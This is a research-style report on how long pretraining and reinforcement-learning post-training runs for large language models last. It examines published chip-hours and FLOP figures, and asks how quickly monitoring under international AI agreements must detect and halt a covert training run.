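# How long frontier AI training runs last, and how fast a covert run must be detected

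## Why the length of a training run limits the time for detection

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. It takes large numbers of specialised chips days, weeks or months, and its output is a file of numbers, called the model's weights, that anyone who obtains it can copy and use elsewhere. Researchers have proposed laws and international agreements that would forbid some runs, usually the largest, or require approval for them. An authority that wants to stop a forbidden run must act before it ends, so the length of the run limits the time available to notice it, confirm the suspicion and intervene.

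### What happens during a run

The weights of a new model start as more or less random numbers. At every step of training, the chips process a batch of examples, calculate the error in the model's predictions, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. A large model does not fit into the memory of one chip, so developers spread the weights over many, and the chips must exchange results before the next step can begin. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how heavy computation and communication alternate about once a second, with every step waiting for the slowest chip. At one step a second, a two-month run takes about five million steps. More chips can share the work within a step, up to a point, but they cannot start a step before the previous one ends.

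Developers train models in two main stages. The first and usually longer stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on examples that developers have chosen for some purpose, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and the training procedure adjusts it based on how the attempts score.

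The same survey rates the computation needed for post-training as only moderate, but finds that gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. Earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs. A rule that covered only pretraining would therefore miss a growing share of what makes models capable. An operator who already has a pretrained model can also skip the long pretraining stage and begin a forbidden run at post-training. The end of post-training is also harder to date, because developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

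A run's wall-clock duration is the calendar time from its start to its end, including stoppages. Hardware fails during runs of this size, so developers save checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model from which they can resume training. Stopping a run for good therefore means preventing the operator from resuming it. Switching off the chips leaves the latest checkpoint intact, and an operator who can move it to another site loses only the work done since it was saved.

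### How to measure a run

The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Rules on AI often use this measure. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives a run above an agreed FLOP threshold as its leading example of unauthorised development.

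A second measure, chip-hours, multiplies the number of chips by the hours each was in use. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. The conversion between FLOP and chip-hours also depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Chips lose some of their speed to waiting and communication, so utilisation in practice stays below 100%. Put together, these quantities give the time the chips need:

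duration = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of a chip × utilisation)

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) estimates how long H100 chips would take to train large models, assuming full utilisation and a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3,640 days of work for one H100. Training a projected model with a trillion weights would take 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, or 1.47 million H100-days (about 35 million chip-hours). At full utilisation, 50,000 H100s would finish the larger job in 29 days. At an illustrative utilisation of 40%, they would take 73 days.

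A limit on computation does not determine how long a training run lasts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use of computing power as the amount that thousands of high-end chips can deliver over multiple months, and notes that frontier development tends to run for months. But 50,000 chips can deliver as much computation in nine days as 5,000 chips deliver in 90. Both runs meet the definition, but an inspector has a tenth of the time to find the shorter one.

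### The condition for stopping a covert run

A covert run is a training run that breaks an agreement or law and that its operator hides from those who check compliance. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to hide one. The operator can use a data centre the authorities don't know about, use a known data centre without declaring it, or declare the computation but lie about what it was. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that an operator might also split a run among many modest sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each.

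One possible remedy is for a data centre to keep accounts of its chips' activities, showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. These accounts can show whether a violation was possible, but whether they do so in time depends on how often they are checked. Even a flawless quarterly audit could come after the model was complete.

Timing depends on two intervals. Detection latency is the time from the start of the covert run to the first alarm. Response time is the time from that alarm to the moment the run stops, and it includes confirming the finding and deciding what to do. A monitoring regime, meaning the full set of sensors, reports, inspections and intelligence that the authority relies on, can stop a covert run only if

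detection latency + response time < wall-clock duration

Suppose a run lasts 60 days and the response takes 20 days. The regime must then raise an alarm by day 40, the detection deadline. Even if an alarm on day 45 is correct, the response ends on day 65, five days after the operator has a finished model.

The time needed to respond to a suspected violation is easy to underestimate. Research on verification mostly treats detecting a violation and stopping it as separate problems, and Baker and colleagues leave enforcement largely outside their scope. They do list possible responses to an ambiguous sign of a violation, in rising order of severity: ask for clarification, open a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks in a narrow area, demand a temporary pause of the computing cluster, or impose partial penalties. Each step takes time, and a government sheltering the run has an incentive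 to answer slowly. If the whole sequence takes longer than the run, the response will come too late even if the verifier detects the run on its first day.

If the operator has to pause the chips temporarily on suspicion, the investigation no longer uses up the time that is left. However, the authority will sometimes halt legitimate work. How often this happens depends on the false-alarm rate, meaning how often a detection method reports training where there is none. This rate also links detection latency to response time. A more sensitive setting gives earlier alarms but more false ones, and a regime that has learned to distrust its alarms will spend longer confirming each of them. A designer who reduces latency this way may therefore lose the time gained to a slower response.

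Some of the danger arrives before the last day of a run. Shavit cites research suggesting that a model's prediction error falls at best logarithmically as computation grows, and infers that missing a violation of less than twice the permitted size may matter little. By the same relationship, if the final stretch of pretraining adds only a little, a run that the authority stops at nine tenths of its length leaves behind a checkpoint nearly as good as the finished model. The latest defensible deadline for detection is therefore the run's duration minus the response time, and a cautious authority would want an earlier one.

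### Where the question comes from

Research on verifying AI agreements has considered the speed of detection from the start. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argued that states must be able to catch defectors quickly as well as reliably, because otherwise harmful defection becomes much more likely. Shavit's paper, which appeared alongside it, proposed a specific design to meet this general requirement, in which chips would log occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory and inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips. The design was meant for large runs that occupy chips for "a span of weeks or months".

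The main calculation in that paper is how many chips inspectors must sample to find evidence of a forbidden run within a set number of days after it ends. Shavit's worked figures use 30 days and a 90% chance of success. The logs are preserved, so inspectors can still read them a month later. The length of the run hardly matters for this purpose. If an operator uses fewer chips for longer, inspectors sample each chip more times during the run, and Shavit puts the resulting increase in the chance of evasion at under 5%.

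Shavit also briefly describes how to catch a run before it is complete, by setting the threshold at a fraction of the forbidden size and sampling chips on a rolling basis. The run's duration then becomes critical, because a snapshot read only after the run ends cannot help stop it.

Later in 2023, a student from the Harvard AI Safety Team took up the point in *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, with mentors from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. The study cites Shavit's proposal and observes that its usefulness depends on how long future runs will be. Longer runs give a developer's own safety researchers more time to examine a model during training, but those researchers can pause a short run if they need to. Outside inspectors can't, and the study notes that if they visit data centres periodically, they might struggle to catch a sufficiently fast run.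 A run shorter than the interval between two visits can begin and end without an inspector present.

### Stopping a run and finding out about it later

Detecting a forbidden training run after it ends may still deter some operators. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", an operator who breaks the rule only if it is possible to go on appearing compliant. A high chance of exposure next month may deter such an operator as well as a high chance of exposure today, in which case the authority never has to stop a run. But later exposure does not deter an operator who thinks the model is worth the penalty. Shavit concedes that once a forbidden run has produced a model, its weights can spread by undetectable copying, and people can deploy it on consumer hardware. Sanctions at that stage cannot undo the violation. What follows covers the harder task of stopping a run before it finishes.

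Some analysts don't base the time limit for detection on the length of a training run. Wasil and colleagues want detection to come before a state has gained any meaningful unauthorised advantage, which might happen before a run ends or well after it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in development by two rival powers and asks how long one has to respond to a secret advance by the other. The limit there is the time a follower needs to catch up with the leader. In Gan's illustrative scenario, that time is 12 months at the start of the pause and falls to 5.74 months after two years, because the supply of computing power keeps growing while development stands still. Gan does not offer these figures as estimates for any real country.

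The deadline for detection depends on the harm that the agreement is meant to prevent. If the fear is that a rival will pull ahead, the other side may still have months to restart its own programme after a single forbidden run ends. If the fear is what the model itself could do in the wrong hands or outside anyone's control, catching up would not remove the danger, so detection must come before the run ends.

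To apply the condition, an authority has to estimate how long the run will last, how soon somebody will notice it, and how long the response will take. Developers have published the lengths of many past runs, but nobody was trying to hide those runs. The time to detection depends on the method used, which researchers can test in advance, at least in simulation. Estimates of the response time have to rely mostly on precedent from other fields, because such an agreement would need institutions that do not yet exist.

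The operator of a covert run has some control over how long it lasts. An operator who knows or guesses the detection deadline can add chips to finish before it, but only within limits. According to the Harvard student's study, training does not parallelise indefinitely, and a developer cannot always make up for lost time by buying more hardware. An authority therefore has to plan for the shortest run a well-equipped violator could manage, which may be much shorter than the average in published records.

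## How long pretraining runs have lasted

Most documented pretraining runs lasted between three weeks and a little over three months. The exception is a model that was still training in early 2025, when its developers estimated that the run would take about seven months. Developers stated few of these lengths directly. They count time in different ways, many publish only chip-hours, and the best-known number for Meta's Llama 3.1 is not the length of a run.

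### Reading a duration from a published record

Some developers report calendar time, others report active time, which excludes stoppages, and many publish chip-hours, which readers must convert to days. An authority that wants to stop a run needs the calendar time, because the chips stay in place and can still be discovered while engineers repair a fault.

*MoFa* (2025), which presents a method for predicting pretraining speed, divides a job's total time into effective training, initial start-up, fault recovery and checkpoint saving. It excludes time spent queuing for the cluster because it assumes that a pretraining job has priority. That assumption did not hold for Salamandra, a family of open models whose developers shared a new cluster with other users. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives effective pretraining times of 36 days for the model with 2 billion weights and 49 days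 for the one with 7 billion. The developers say the calendar time was slightly longer, because new hardware carried a higher risk of faulty chips, the cluster needed maintenance and tests, and once other users had arrived, every restart had to wait until enough machines were free.

DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, offers the cleanest conversion from chip-hours to days. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. The calculation is

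days = chip-hours ÷ number of chips ÷ 24

2,664,000 ÷ 2,048 ÷ 24 = 54.2 days

Two other figures in the same report support the result. DeepSeek needed 3.7 days to train on each trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so training on 14.8 trillion took about 55 days. DeepSeek also states that pretraining took less than two months, or at most about 61 days of calendar time. A large gap between active and calendar time is unlikely because the team never had to return to an earlier checkpoint.

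Even for DeepSeek's run, the length depends on where pretraining ends. After the main run, DeepSeek used another 119,000 chip-hours to train the model to handle longer texts, which would have taken 2.4 days on the full cluster. Some developers count this step as part of pretraining, while others, including DeepSeek, list it separately.

### When the division goes wrong

The length of a training run can't be calculated from its chip-hours without knowing how many chips it used. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss, a 120-billion-weight model that OpenAI released openly, but leaves the number of chips blank. The run would have taken about 85 days on 1,024 chips, or 11 days on 8,192.

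A published chip count can mislead too, if it is the peak number in use. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports the chip-hours, days and number of chips for each stage of training an Italian model with 16 billion weights. Pretraining took 235,000 chip-hours and lasted about 23 days on up to 512 A100s, the generation of Nvidia chip before the H100. Dividing the chip-hours by 512 gives only 19 days. The two figures agree if the team used about 426 chips on average.

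Dividing chip-hours by the number of chips gives a much larger error for the next stage, which trained the model to handle long texts. That stage used 2,000 chip-hours on up to 512 chips, which implies about four hours, but the team reports about 20. The stage after that used 12,000 chip-hours on 64 chips, which implies nearly eight days. The team reports seven, so some of the published numbers must be rounded. All the stages, including fine-tuning, add up to roughly 41 days. Pretraining accounts for 93% of the chip-hours but only a little over half of the time.

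Clusters can also grow in the middle of a run. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Trinity Mini, one of the smaller models in the open Trinity family, was moved from 64 chips to 512 during training. Work that took the larger cluster an hour would have taken the smaller one about eight. Dividing the run's total chip-hours by 512 would therefore underestimate its length, by an amount that depends on when the move took place.

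The reported chip-hours also need checking. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists chip-hours for every stage behind a model for Indian languages, but leaves out tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. For one stage, it counts all the time the team held the cluster, including start-up and recovery from failures. DeepSeek's total similarly omits earlier research and small-scale experiments. These omissions matter because an inspector might notice the discarded attempts before the successful run began.

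### A check with arithmetic

A reader can often catch a bad figure by calculating how fast the chips would have had to work. As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token, so the rule counts only those active weights. EngGPT2 has 3 billion active weights and trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, which gives 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Ciarfaglia and colleagues, working from chip-hours and measured utilisation, estimate 5.5 × 10^22 for pretraining, which is close enough for a rough check.

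Gemma-SEA-LION-9B, a model for Southeast Asian languages, appears in the same government guide as gpt-oss. Its developers continued the pretraining of an existing model on about 200 billion tokens. The guide lists eight H100s and 1,350 chip-hours, which implies a run of seven days. But the rule of thumb gives 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, and to finish in seven days each chip would have had to perform 2.2 × 10^15 operations per second, more than twice the peak speed that Shavit assumed for an H100. The listed hours can therefore cover only part of the training, so seven days is not a usable estimate of the run's length. For a larger sibling with 70 billion weights, the same calculation gives a believable 31% of peak speed.

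The check also works on modelled durations. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on a method for updating a model's weights, estimates training time for Kimi K2, a Chinese model with 32 billion active weights. It assumes 2,048 H100s running at 40% utilisation rather than using a cluster the developer reported. On those assumptions, the rule of thumb gives about 2.7 days per trillion tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active weights, the same assumptions give 3.1 days per trillion, but DeepSeek measured 3.7 on 2,048 chips of similar speed, so an estimate of this kind can easily be too short.

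### Llama 3.1 and the 54 days

The best-known figure is 54 days, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, but it covers only part of the run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in a "54-day snapshot period of pre-training", which Meta's engineers chose to analyse. Other papers repeat the figure next to the size of the cluster, as *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) does with its 16,384 H100s, so it is easily mistaken for the length of the whole run.

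The chip-hours point to something longer. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), citing an earlier author, puts the total at 30.84 million H100-hours:

30,840,000 ÷ 16,384 ÷ 24 = 78.4 days

In 54 days, a cluster of that size could have supplied only about 21 million chip-hours. Meta reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. The run therefore took 78 days if the 30.84 million chip-hours cover all the time Meta held the chips, and up to 87 days if they cover only the useful time.

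Neither figure is certain. The hours are for the post-trained model, so they may include some post-training, in which case pretraining was shorter. If part of the run used fewer than 16,384 chips, pretraining was longer.

The amount of computation required suggests that the Llama 3 run lasted 78 days rather than 54. Training on the 15 trillion tokens that Ciarfaglia and colleagues give for Llama 3 needed about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. To finish in 54 days, the chips would have had to average 48% of their peak speed, including stoppages. Over 78 days, the average falls to 33%. The *Dion3* paper calls 40% typical of mixture-of-experts models on H100s at the scale of Kimi K2, and EngGPT2 averaged 21% on its older chips. An average of 48% would have been unusually high for a cluster that stopped several times a day.

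Of the 466 interruptions, 419 were unexpected. The rest were planned, and automated maintenance alone caused at least one stop a day. *TrainMover* (2024), which describes a system for keeping training jobs running through interruptions, puts the average time between failures at 2.7 hours for the Llama 3 cluster and 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 chips. One broken machine can halt thousands of others because every training step waits for the slowest chip.

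A run that stops this often is practical only if it restarts quickly. To spend 90% of its time on training with a stop every 2.7 hours, Meta could lose at most about 16 minutes per stop, including the work done since the last checkpoint. Its engineers reduced the time needed to start jobs and save checkpoints, and built tools to diagnose faults faster.

Earlier runs went less smoothly. Meta's logs for OPT-175B, a language model trained on 992 A100s, record more than 40 interruptions in two weeks. The survey of distributed training that cites those logs also describes a case in which failures wasted 56% of total time. At that rate, 30 days of useful training would take 68 calendar days.

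Failures give inspectors more time to detect a covert run because they make it last longer. A violator with new or unfamiliar hardware may have many failures, but an authority cannot rely on them to slow the run much. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips despite an average of more than eight interruptions a day. Training resumed after each one, so an idle cluster does not necessarily mean that a run has ended.

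### The runs on record

The table lists runs with a published duration, or enough published information to calculate one. FLOP figures come from the rule of thumb unless the last column gives another basis. Years are the models' release years, except for Salamandra, which has the year of its developers' report.

| Model | Chips | Pretraining FLOP | Days | Basis for the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
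| GPT-4 (2023) | about 25,000 A100s | 1.3–2.6 × 10^25 | 90–100 | Leaked data, reported by Transformer; FLOP assumes 21–40% utilisation |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 16,384 H100s | 3.6 × 10^25 | 78–87 | Calculated from second-hand chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800s | 3.3 × 10^24 | 54 | Calculated from the developer's chip-hours; the developer also reports "less than two months" |
| Salamandra 7B (2025) | – | – | 49 | Developers' figure for active time |
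| Salamandra 40B (2025) | – | – | about 215 | Developers' estimate for an unfinished run |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 4,096 Nvidia chips | 6.3 × 10^24 | 61 | Calculated from second-hand, rounded chip-hours |
| Olmo 3.1 32B (2025) | 1,024 H100s | 1.2 × 10^24 | 56 | Calculated from second-hand chip-hours; may include later stages |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 2,048 B300s | 1.3 × 10^24 | 33 | Company's statement in the press |
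| EngGPT2 (2026) | up to 512 A100s | 5.5 × 10^22 | 23 | Developers' figures for days and FLOP |

The GPT-4 row has the weakest support. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 news article, attributes the figures to leaked data that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined. The figures are at least consistent with each other. At full speed, 25,000 A100s running for 95 days would perform 6.4 × 10^25 operations, and ordinary utilisation reduces that to the range in the table. The same article implies roughly 10^25 operations.

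The chip and training-hour figures for Apertus and Olmo 3.1, both open models, come from the government guide. It gives one total of training hours for each model without separating the stages, so Olmo's 56 days may include some post-training.

Among the runs in the table that used more than 10^24 FLOP, Trinity Large's was the shortest. Its developer, the American start-up Arcee AI, told the news site The Decoder that it trained the base model in 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto*, published during the run, confirms the number of chips and says the model was planned for release in January 2026. The company is the only source for the length of the run.

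Those 33 days were a small part of the project. Glenn Lockwood, in his notes on the model, records a budget of $20 million for four models over six months, and suspects that some of the changes to Trinity Large's design resulted from failed runs. Sirovatka and colleagues do report that their initial runs became unstable, which led them to change how the model distributes work among its experts. Training also sped up during the final run. After 4.9 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens, the team began to process more text in each step to improve throughput, and a later software upgrade made training about 5% faster. An estimate of the end date based on the first week's speed would therefore have been too late.

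DeepSeek-V3 and Arcee's Trinity Large were trained on the same number of chips. DeepSeek-V3 needed about two and a half times as much computation but took only 1.6 times as long, even though its chips were older. DeepSeek got about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second from each chip, and Arcee got about 2.3 × 10^14. Arcee was using some of the first large B300 systems, whose firmware and software were still causing trouble, while DeepSeek had tuned its software heavily for its own cluster. An estimate based on the chips' peak speed would have got the difference in length between the two runs wrong.

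### Why the largest models of 2026 are missing

The table includes none of the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google released in 2026. These companies sell access to their models without releasing the weights, and they also have commercial reasons to say little about training. Late in 2026 OpenAI took the unusual step of publishing a measure of prediction error for 13 of the models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyse these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that the company hesitated because publishing the numbers gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

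Competitors might learn more from the length of a pretraining run than from the model's prediction error, which measures how good the model is but not how long it took to train. A competitor who knew the length and roughly how large the cluster was could estimate the total computation, then use that and the prediction error to judge how efficient the company's methods were.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate when a run ended. The blogger sshh, in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, gave models multiple-choice questions about events on particular days and looked for the date after which their answers got worse. He estimates that Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards share one pretraining run whose data ends in late December 2025, and that the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family was finished around late February 2026. Both estimates depend on developers adding text until shortly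 before the run ends. The method does not show when a run started, so it cannot measure how long the run lasted. The post mentions a "multi-month run", but only as background on how laboratories generally work.

Leaks have the same limitation. The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year* relays a report that Meta had finished pretraining a model codenamed Avocado. The report gives a latest possible end date for the run but no start date.

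Open models are better documented, though not always reliably. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked 41 releases of downloadable models, from 17 families, against 24 disclosure requirements from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers' openness. Only two releases met the requirement on the duration of development, and only two met the one on the computation used in the final training run.

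Some reports that received a failing mark in that audit did give chip-hours, but did not explain the method behind them, or did not make clear which hours belonged to pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose run is among the easiest to reconstruct, met only five of the 24 requirements. Newer releases do not reliably score higher. DeepSeek's score fell from six for its early models to three for V4-Flash in 2026. The score covers many kinds of information, so the decline alone does not show that DeepSeek has stopped reporting training time.

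Regulators may hold some of the missing figures. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes training time, and to provide it on request to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The Act's code of practice contains a standard form for this documentation. The Act does not require developers to make the training time public.

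What developers publish affects any statistic about run lengths. Epoch AI, for example, studies training time with a sample of 38 large language models, each among the five largest by computation when it was released. The sample excludes models without an estimated duration, and the developers with the most chips now publish the least.

The direction of this bias is unclear. The missing runs are probably larger than most of those in the table, which would make them longer, but the companies behind them also own far bigger clusters, which would make them shorter. The possibility that they are shorter matters more for setting a detection deadline, because the developers best able to train quickly have the fewest published durations.

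### What separates weeks from months

The evidence suggests that finished runs above 10^24 FLOP lasted between 33 and about 100 days. DeepSeek-V3's 54 days, near the middle of that range, is firmly supported, but the lower end comes from a company's statement to the press and the upper end from a leak. Smaller or poorly supplied projects can fall outside the range. EngGPT2 took 23 days, and Salamandra's largest model was expected to take 215.

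The length of a training run grows far more slowly than the computation it uses, because developers gather more chips for bigger runs. Llama 3.1 405B took about 660 times as much computation as EngGPT2 but lasted only three to four times as long. Meta's cluster did roughly 190 times as much useful work per day as the one used for EngGPT2.

At the pace it kept up for Llama, Meta's cluster would have trained DeepSeek-V3 in about seven days instead of 54. In practice, the run would have taken somewhat longer, because a smaller job is harder to spread efficiently over 16,384 chips.

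Runs take months when chips are few or shared. Salamandra's developers had to wait their turn on a shared cluster. Arcee's team had limited time and hardware, so it designed Trinity Large for speed from the start, with only four of the model's 256 specialised components active for any token.

Large companies face a different constraint, since chips used for a training run cannot serve customers at the same time. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible". The company needed those chips to answer users' requests and run experiments. An operator with no customers could commit nearly all of its chips to one run and might finish well before a commercial developer with the same hardware.

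## How long post-training runs last

The post-training runs with a published length took between three days and three weeks, mostly on far fewer chips than pretraining needs. An operator who already has a pretrained model could finish such a run before an authority confirmed its first alarm. However, most of these records come from small developers or from early 2025. The largest companies have since put much more computation into RL and say little about how long their RL runs take.

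### What post-training adds

Pretraining leaves a model with a lot of knowledge and little skill in using it. After pretraining, the larger model in Olmo 3, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, solved 44% of the problems in MATH, a standard mathematics test. The final reasoning version, Olmo 3.1 Think, solved 96%. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) takes the two scores from different test suites, so the gap is approximate. RL was only the last part of post-training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), an audit of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, attributes 8 to 13 points on tests of following instructions and 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning to RL.

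Post-training can also replace some pretraining. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that until about September 2024, most language models took 100 times as much computation to pretrain as to post-train. New methods for teaching models to reason then allowed developers to cut pretraining roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old kind. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the test.

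GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less computation in final training than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. It probably took more when experiments are included. Epoch attributes the decrease in final training computation to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on post-training a smaller model. Doing the same with a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and training data than OpenAI had time for, with competitors catching up. Larger models also take longer to work through practice tasks, which slows every experiment.

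The saving in computation shortens the time available to detect a run even when the operator has to pretrain a model from scratch. If a cluster needed 90 days to pretrain the larger model, it would need about nine days to pretrain a model that takes a tenth of the computation, plus the time for post-training.

Post-training has limits, though. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems and found that scores rise along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling. A larger model had a higher ceiling, so a violator's result depends heavily on the best pretrained model it can get hold of. They describe the curve with a formula:

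share of the possible gain = 1 ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

C is the computation spent so far, M is the amount that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose B is 1 and the operator plans to continue until C is four times M. The finished model would have 80% of the possible gain. If an authority stopped the run halfway, the model would already have 67%, or five sixths of the gain the operator planned. As with pretraining, stopping the run near its end may therefore achieve very little.

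### The runs on record

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. Its developers first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with RL. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, which is just over eight days on a quarter as many chips as were used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Khatri and colleagues put the computation at 3.75% of that used for pretraining. R1 itself took "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours" on the same number of chips, though 80 hours is only 3.3 days.

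DeepSeek used answers from the earlier run, R1-Zero, to prepare R1 for its main RL stage, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training methods. The two training periods add up to about 12 days. Creating data for fine-tuning took another 5,000 chip-hours, or about ten hours on 512 chips. If responding to an alarm takes 20 days, as in the earlier example, even an alarm on the first day would come too late.

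A 512-chip cluster is also small, about a tenth the size of the 5,000-chip sites that Scher and Thiergart feared an operator might split a run across.

Olmo 3 has the most complete timeline. Ettinger and colleagues report that 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the first 32-billion-weight reasoning model. Pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 of those days, and post-training took about nine. The 56 days listed for Olmo among the pretraining runs above therefore include post-training.

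Those nine days involved a lot of repetition. The team fine-tuned four versions of the model in parallel for 36 hours, each with a different setting for how much the weights change at each step, and spent another 12 hours comparing and combining them. A further stage, which trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, needed about 18 hours but stretched over several days because the cluster was unstable. The final RL runs took about five days, including at least one lost to technical problems. The team worked this quickly partly because it had developed its methods on smaller models beforehand.

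After releasing Olmo 3, the team continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. This is the longest post-training run in the table below. Morrison and colleagues count 95,900 chip-hours for RL on the 32-billion-weight reasoning model, which equals nearly 18 days on 224 chips or five days on about 800. It is unclear which period that total covers, so the reported number of days is a better source for the run's length.

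Smaller projects show that the length of post-training depends only weakly on the amount of computation. Ciarfaglia and colleagues report about ten days of post-training for EngGPT2, on 16 to 64 chips. That was less than 2% of the project's chip-hours but about a quarter of its training time. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a second stage of RL that took 76.4 hours for a model with 30 billion weights and used a reported 1,223 chip-hours, which implies 16 chips. Across the project's two model sizes, RL used 1,697 chip-hours, about five times as much as all the other training combined. Failed attempts used another 775. The developers started from existing models, as a violator with few chips probably would.

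| Model | Stage | Chips | Days | Basis for the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | RL | 512 H800s | 8.3 | Developers' figure of about 198 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Training after R1-Zero | 512 H800s | 3.3–4 | Developers' two figures |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B (2025) | All post-training | up to 1,024 H100s | 9 | Developers' calendar time; final RL runs took about 5 days |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (2025) | Continued RL | 224 H100s | 21 | Developers' calendar time |
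| EngGPT2 (2026) | All post-training | 16–64 A100s | 10 | Developers' figure |
| CantoneseLLM v2 30B (2026) | Second RL stage | 16 | 3.2 | Developers' figure of 76.4 hours |

The table leaves out one large run because its length is unknown. Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 chip-hours to train a model with 8 billion weights on Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. The run updated the weights 7,400 times in succession. It would have lasted 42 days with 100 chips, or about four days with 1,000, but only if the system could complete an update every 49 seconds.

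Commercial developers have scaled up RL further. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in RL computation from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. xAI said that the RL computation for Grok 4 rivalled that for pretraining. Its claim doesn't include a duration, but if both stages ran on the same chips at the same speed, they would have lasted about equally long.

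RL usually uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% utilisation for pretraining. For RL, it assumes 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The developers of EngGPT2 measured utilisation well below 10% in post-training. At 24% utilisation in pretraining and 8% in RL, the same number of operations would take three times as long in RL. If xAI was comparing chip-hours instead of operations, its claim already accounts for RL's lower utilisation.

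### Why extra chips may not shorten an RL run

After each RL update, the system copies the new weights to the chips that generate attempts, and the model starts on the next batch of tasks.

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Adding chips allows more attempts to run side by side but does little to speed up any one of them. Attempts that use tools also have to wait for the tools, for instance while a program runs. If every update has to wait for all the attempts in its batch, the run can't be shorter than

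shortest duration = number of updates × time for the slowest attempt

A run of 1,000 successive updates, each of which waits one hour, lasts 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. Doubling the number of chips does not change the duration. At the same pace, a run with as many updates as Khatri and colleagues' run would last more than 300 days.

One slow attempt can hold up a whole cluster. In the longer RL stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, a typical update of the 30-billion-parameter model took 889 seconds, and 87% of that time was spent generating attempts. The average attempt was about 3,700 tokens long, but a few reached the limit of 16,384 tokens and took up most of the time.

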